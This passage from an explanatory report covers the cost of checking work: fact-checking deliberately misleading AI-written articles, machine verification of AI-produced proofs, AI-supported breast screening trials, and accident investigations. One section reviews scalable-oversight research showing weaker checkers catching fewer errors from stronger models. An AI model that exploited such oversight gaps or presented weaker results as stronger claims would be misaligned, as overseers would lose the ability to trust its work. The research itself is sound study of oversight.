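Huang and colleagues measured the cost of both generating and checking misleading articles in VEX-Bench, the study mentioned earlier. They had seven language models invent false articles or distort true ones, using seven methods on 60 topics, which produced 5,880 articles. A fact-checking agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web for evidence about the claims. The table gives the average cost per article in US cents for five of the models and for all seven together.

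| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

Huang and colleagues took the cost of writing from the companies' billing data but estimated the cost of checking. They counted 2.5 cents for each web search and added the cost of the agent's text, which they calculated from its length and the price of Sonnet 4.6. The searches, between four and five per article, made up almost two thirds of the checking cost. Without them, checking would still have cost about 4.4 times as much as writing.

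The ratios differ mainly because the cost of writing an article varied more than thirtyfold between models, while checking one always cost between 15 and 22 cents. If writing became free, the ratio would be infinite, but checking 1,000 articles would still cost about $180. An organisation planning its review budget therefore needs to know the cost of checking each item and can ignore the ratio.

Even 18 cents is probably too low for a reliable answer, because the agent could not consult experts or read private records and so left some claims unresolved. Half an hour of a person's time at $40 an hour would cost $20, more than a hundred times the agent's bill. Checking only a few claims is also risky when most of an article is true. In articles rewritten with one of the methods, the agent found support for 83% of the claims, compared with about 96% in the originals, so someone who checked two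 or three could easily miss the distortion. The rewritten articles were deliberately misleading, however, and an honest author could make checking much cheaper by giving a source for each claim.

### A proof certified in a day

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which is slow even when the proof is short. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a June 2026 experiment in which AI systems had 24 hours to answer research problems whose known human solutions ran to at most eight pages. Referees met for two days to judge the answers.

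A proof assistant is software that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the checking. As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and the proof can come from anyone or anything. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", which arises because mathematicians cannot personally verify everything they rely on.

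The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. At ten seconds a line, a person working forty hours a week would need about 23 years to read the 17 million lines of code.

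*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged each check of the proof as it finished, and shows that computers needed less than a day. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 Universal Time on the day of release. About two hours later, an independently written checker accepted the whole proof after running for 28 minutes on a machine doing 80 computations in parallel. Another checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 computations in parallel and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Five files at first exceeded a third checker's time limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

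The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The volunteers had confirmed four things:

- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people reported;
- the theorem that it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

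The last of these guards against faults in Lean, which earlier in the year had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy with no executable code, in case the original files contained hidden malicious code.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his checks a day later, and that the slowest check took five hours. At ten seconds a line, a person could read this version in only about five weeks. Sernau also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long, so the shortest proof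 is not necessarily the easiest to follow.

Nobody has added up the volunteers' hours. Turning an argument into Lean also takes time. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI's figures in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise it. They generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read full-time. Nobody has to read them to check the proof, because a computer can check the formal version automatically.

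### A month for Yang–Mills

On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the proof existed in Lean and in a 1,147-page version for human readers. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which decided to check it before making it public.

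On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) were still checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). A week later, the committee was releasing the proof with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. By 25 November, thirty days after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues had checked and reported on the first submission.

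A computer could check whether the proof was valid. The delay arose mainly because the committee had to find out whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

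With the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had done most of this work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone proved it, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. That probably explains much of the difference between a day and a month. But the month is elapsed time rather than hours of labour, and the committee spent some of it on questions of credit and publication.

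After outside complaints about secrecy, the committee also changed the order in which it worked. It decided not to hold anything back until physicists had agreed on a policy, and it released OpenAI's remaining material immediately, marked as unassessed, with its own assessments to follow. It still thinks a short, fixed delay before release is valuable, because readers can then learn from the start what a proof does and does not establish.

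### Proving the wrong theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such claims, gives a small example of a faulty statement. A line of Lean appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

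No valid proof of that statement could exist, so a successful proof rules out this kind of mistake. It does not rule out a statement that is true but weaker than intended, as OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was. In October OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered more, but readers could easily assume that Lean code accompanying a paper proves its main result.

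Even checking a theorem's statement can take a long time. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. At 30 seconds a line, an expert would need about 47 hours to check them. Xena knew of nobody who said they had checked the definitions of some of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

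A public announcement can also claim more than the theorem proves. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that when OpenAI published the proof, the documents narrowed the company's earlier claim. A proof checker only checks the proof against a formal statement, so people still have to check whether that statement supports the announcement.

### Verified software

Programmers can use the same method on software, but this used to take an enormous amount of work. Specialists spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had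 to fix bugs it had found.

The two projects proved different kinds of things, so dividing one cost by the other would be misleading. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code follows a detailed specification. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out an important class of attacks, but the programs could still give wrong answers. Still, the cost has fallen enough to make proofs practical for ordinary libraries, when they once justified years of effort only for critical systems.

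The gap between what a specification requires and what people want is easiest to see when the specification is short. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. He says the proof holds "for every possible input", but the theorem, which he gives elsewhere, is that compressing any data of less than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

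A pair of programs that did nothing would satisfy that theorem, because the data would still come back unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover the size of the compressed file or the time compression takes. The test suite may cover some of this. A reviewer can read the theorem in a minute, but then has to think about what is missing from it.

Sometimes a proof covers a model of the program rather than the program itself. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, the proofs concern a model of Cedar written in Lean, and engineers run the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. This tests, but does not prove, that the production code matches the model.

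### Checks that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also reject correct work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI models fix real faults in open-source software and automated tests grade the results. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires something that isn't in the task description, such as a particular error message.

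Suppose an AI submits 100 changes, 80 of them correct. The tests reject 18 of the 20 faulty changes, but also 10 of the correct ones. If the team discards all 28, it loses an eighth of the correct changes. If it reviews each for 20 minutes, it needs more than nine hours to check changes the tests had already rejected. Either way, two faulty changes pass the tests.

Answer keys written by experts can also contain errors. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched nearly 90% of the human solutions. When the researchers showed the model the solutions it hadn't matched, it pointed out subtle errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3 in computing.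 The physicist Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in almost every one.

### Understanding takes longer

Certifying the Riemann proof took a day, but explaining it is taking much longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses OpenAI's full solution to a problem he partly solved in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, since there is said to be a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

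Even before AI wrote their proofs, mathematicians sometimes verified a proof without fully understanding it. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin did this with a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about it. The team confirmed the proof with minor corrections and even simplified it.

For a theorem, waiting for an explanation does little harm, because a correct proof stays correct. But software and its uses keep changing, so whoever maintains a verified program has to judge whether its specification still covers what matters, which a computer check of the proof can't establish.

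## Trials of handing the checking to machines

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so people can rely on its result for whatever the formal statement covers. Most work has no such check, and an organisation short of reviewers may hand some of the checking to an AI system that makes mistakes of its own. The best evidence that this can work comes from breast cancer screening.

### Breast screening in Sweden

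In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which tested whether one radiologist could be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI support.

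The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan in the top category, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to read the scan before turning on the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

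| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years.

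Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and it passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

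Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The two groups of women should have been similar at the start, so most of the extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have appeared more than two years later, or never. Many were small invasive cancers, and radiologists with AI did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which suggests that earlier detection accounts for much of the difference. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that researchers still need to study these women's later screenings.

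Several features of the task probably helped. Biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which scans contained cancer, so developers can train and test a system on known outcomes. Radiologists also ask the same question about the same kind of image every time. And the AI's score directed their effort to the riskiest scans, much as choosing by risk helped the reviewer with 30 items.

Sorting the scans may also have weakened the low-prevalence effect, because cancers were probably much more common in the top category. Radiologists found cancer in one in 157 women in the AI group. If, say, four fifths of those cancers were in the top category, about one in 14 scans there contained one. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores for this reason, hoping to make them more willing to recall women with high-risk scans and less willing to recall the others.

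The radiologists also overruled many of the AI's warnings. It flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made.

MASAI handed most of the second readings to AI, but a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, as the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

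### Scans that no radiologist reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which the AI classified low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women's scans also went through standard double reading, so nobody depended on the AI alone. Compared with double reading, the AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women, too many to pass the trial's test for recalls.

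Extra recalls matter because they take far longer than readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that a reading in Norway's screening programme takes a median of 25 seconds. Even at a minute each, readings took up only 9% of the working time of radiologists at the country's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free about 4.5% of their time. Assessing a recalled woman takes about an hour, so by these figures the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to just under 5%.

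### Early critics and debates

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in AI-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs so that the researchers would know what there was to find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. However, it reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

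The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. People who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques reached that conclusion only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had chosen which answers to recheck, so the difference partly reflects how well it picked them.

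In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Making the AIs more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy in debates but reduced it when one AI argued alone.

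Debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked. Supplying missing evidence is an easier problem than helping judges assess work they can see in full but find too difficult to follow.

### When the checker is weaker than the producer

Better AI produces fewer errors, but the remaining ones tend to be harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and check one another's answers. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking too, but on some of the hardest problems a strong checker was hardly more useful than a weak one.

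*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four simulated games. It measured the gap between models in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven games. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games, and the rates were lower for overseeing still stronger systems. These estimates take into account the option of using a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Oversight has to succeed at every step of the chain, so three steps with an 80% success rate each give an overall rate of only 51%. The games are much simpler than real oversight, so the downward trend matters more than the exact percentages.

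A weak AI model can judge solutions better under certain conditions if another model critiques them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved judgements in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

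In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critique to read. This drop in checking resembles automation complacency in people. Where the critic did help, one critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument only added to the cost. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

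*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AIs work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the collaborative procedure than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. However, there were only two answers to choose from, so 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

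Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised human accuracy to 65%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

### When extra checking is worth the money

A checker can also use more resources than it saves. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) tested several ways of checking an AI agent that fixes software faults in about 46 steps per task. In the selective method, a small model scores each step the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks one.

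The table shows the results for MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 tasks. The last column gives the extra cost per additional task solved, as a multiple of the cost of one unchecked attempt.

| Method | Tasks solved | Relative cost | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | – |
| Small model checks selected steps (3.4%) | 77.2% | 1.09 | 5 |
| Small model checks every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 135 |
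| Agent checks every step itself | 75.3% | 3.35 | No extra tasks solved |
| Agent makes three attempts and picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 | 660 |

Selective checking therefore makes sense if solving one more task is worth more than about five ordinary attempts. The last column is only a rough guide, because the differences in tasks solved are small compared with the variation between runs. Zou and colleagues also treated the small model as free to run, so using it actually costs more than these figures show.

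The last row shows how much of the possible gain a poor checker can miss. At least one of the three attempts was correct for 82.2% of the tasks. A perfect checker would therefore have added 6.7 percentage points, but the agent's own choice added only 0.4.

Evidence from ordinary software projects is less detailed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 1.02 million proposed code changes in 207 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Reviews involving AI agents reached decisions faster but were no better in quality, both in projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that adopted agents quickly. The study was observational, so agents may have reviewed changes that were easier to decide on.

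### Shared blind spots

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

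| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Adding more checkers of the same kind does not catch the faults that they all miss. Suppose that all models of one type miss the same 5 faults in every 100, and each model misses another 5 at random. One model misses 10 faults, two together miss about 5.3, and ten together still miss about 5.

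The results from Zou and colleagues give a rough idea of how often one model fails repeatedly on the same task. A single attempt failed on 24.5% of tasks. If failures were independent, three attempts at each task would all have failed on only 1.5% of tasks, but they did on 17.8%. So when one attempt failed, the chance that all three did was about 73%. These figures are for solving tasks rather than checking work, and some tasks may have been very hard or had faulty tests. Still, asking the same model again is far from getting an independent opinion.

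Different models may work better together than similar ones. Lu and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that checking was particularly effective when the checker and the producer came from different model families. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to a right one. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

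People and machines may also miss different things. That could be one reason a single radiologist with AI did so well in MASAI compared with two radiologists without it, although the AI's marks and scores also changed how the radiologist read the scan.

### The cost in skill

People who delegate checking may lose the ability to do it themselves. After the Polish colonoscopy centres described earlier introduced AI, their doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell by about a fifth. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. A better test would introduce AI at centres in a random order and compare detection rates in unaided examinations between centres that already had it and centres still waiting.

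MASAI provides little evidence that radiologists who use AI stay as good at reading scans without it. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, so they kept practising without AI, unlike radiologists in a programme that uses AI for every scan. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, which would have made the AI look better than it was.

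There is no sign of a sharp decline in radiologists' skill at finding cancers without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the trial's first analysis, which covered 80,033 participants. The figure for the whole trial was 5.0, but this comparison is too coarse to reveal a small loss of skill.

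Fading skills matter most when the AI is unavailable. In MASAI, it failed to score 368 scans, which then needed ordinary double reading. A hospital could keep radiologists in practice by having them double-read a random tenth of scans without AI. At MASAI's rates, this would reduce the saving in readings from 44% to 40%. However, these scans would include too few cancers to test any one radiologist well. Someone who reads 5,000 scans a year would see only about three cancers in the 500 they read without AI, so the hospital would have to combine results from many radiologists or test them on old scans with known outcomes.

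## Accident investigations: trading firms, missile batteries, cars and aircraft

In the trials described so far, researchers chose the task and usually knew the right answers. Accident investigators work backwards from a failure to find out what the machine did, what the people responsible for it could see, and how long they had to act.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, its order router sent out millions of orders by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

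The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In 2003 Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

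In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

On 1 August, orders that used this setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

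Knight's staff could have noticed the problem an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. But the firm's main risk display could not stop the trading, did not show limits and raised no alarms, so it was useful only to someone who knew the limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

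Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic limit on the router could have. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so new orders triggered it there too, and the losses grew faster. Undoing an update is often a sensible response to a fault that appears after it, but here the earlier version contained the code that was causing the losses.

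Knight had no procedure that told its staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff could have disconnected the router without first understanding the fault. If the loss was proportional to the time the router ran, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, instead of the box for dollars.

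The trader did check the order's size. The field they looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was down and the price had defaulted to −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

Next, a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest soft. The most useful warning, about the order's total value, was at the bottom of the list. It should have backed up the trader's own check, but the same failed data feed had disabled both, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the value.

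The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final window showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the $444 billion.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| Soft blocks and the final window stopped them | 0 | $0 |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
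| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the total, while warnings that a person could dismiss stopped none of it. The trading algorithm also helped by spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

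Two teams should have noticed the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' trades. That desk's screen showed 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds, but its staff did not escalate them. As prices fell, they answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out what was happening. They learned that Citigroup was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order.

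The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a related trade. They expected the risk system to show a positive position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. They cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. The trader had known what figure to expect in both checks, but the second worked because it used a different system, which the missing data had not affected.

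Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The block would have stopped the whole order, but Citigroup did not install it in London until eleven days after the accident. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, staff had also raised the price movement needed to suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. On another system, traders had changed a limit on order size 985 times in about 14 months without the required approval.

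### Patriot missile batteries

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve firing, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at the crew. The crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

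The battery's crew had little other information. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see what was happening in the wider airspace.

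The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

After this, commanders put launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed in April. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. By his account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile to hit, and the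 interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the military concluded operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Involving more people did not prevent the error, perhaps because they all relied on what the Patriot system showed them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. An error rate of one in a million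 would produce two mistakes in two million chances.

The Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and improving the identification system, which had performed very poorly.

More control helps only if operators can judge what the system shows them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and crews' training did not cover it. The Army trained crews in rote drills and often put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly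 against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its mode.

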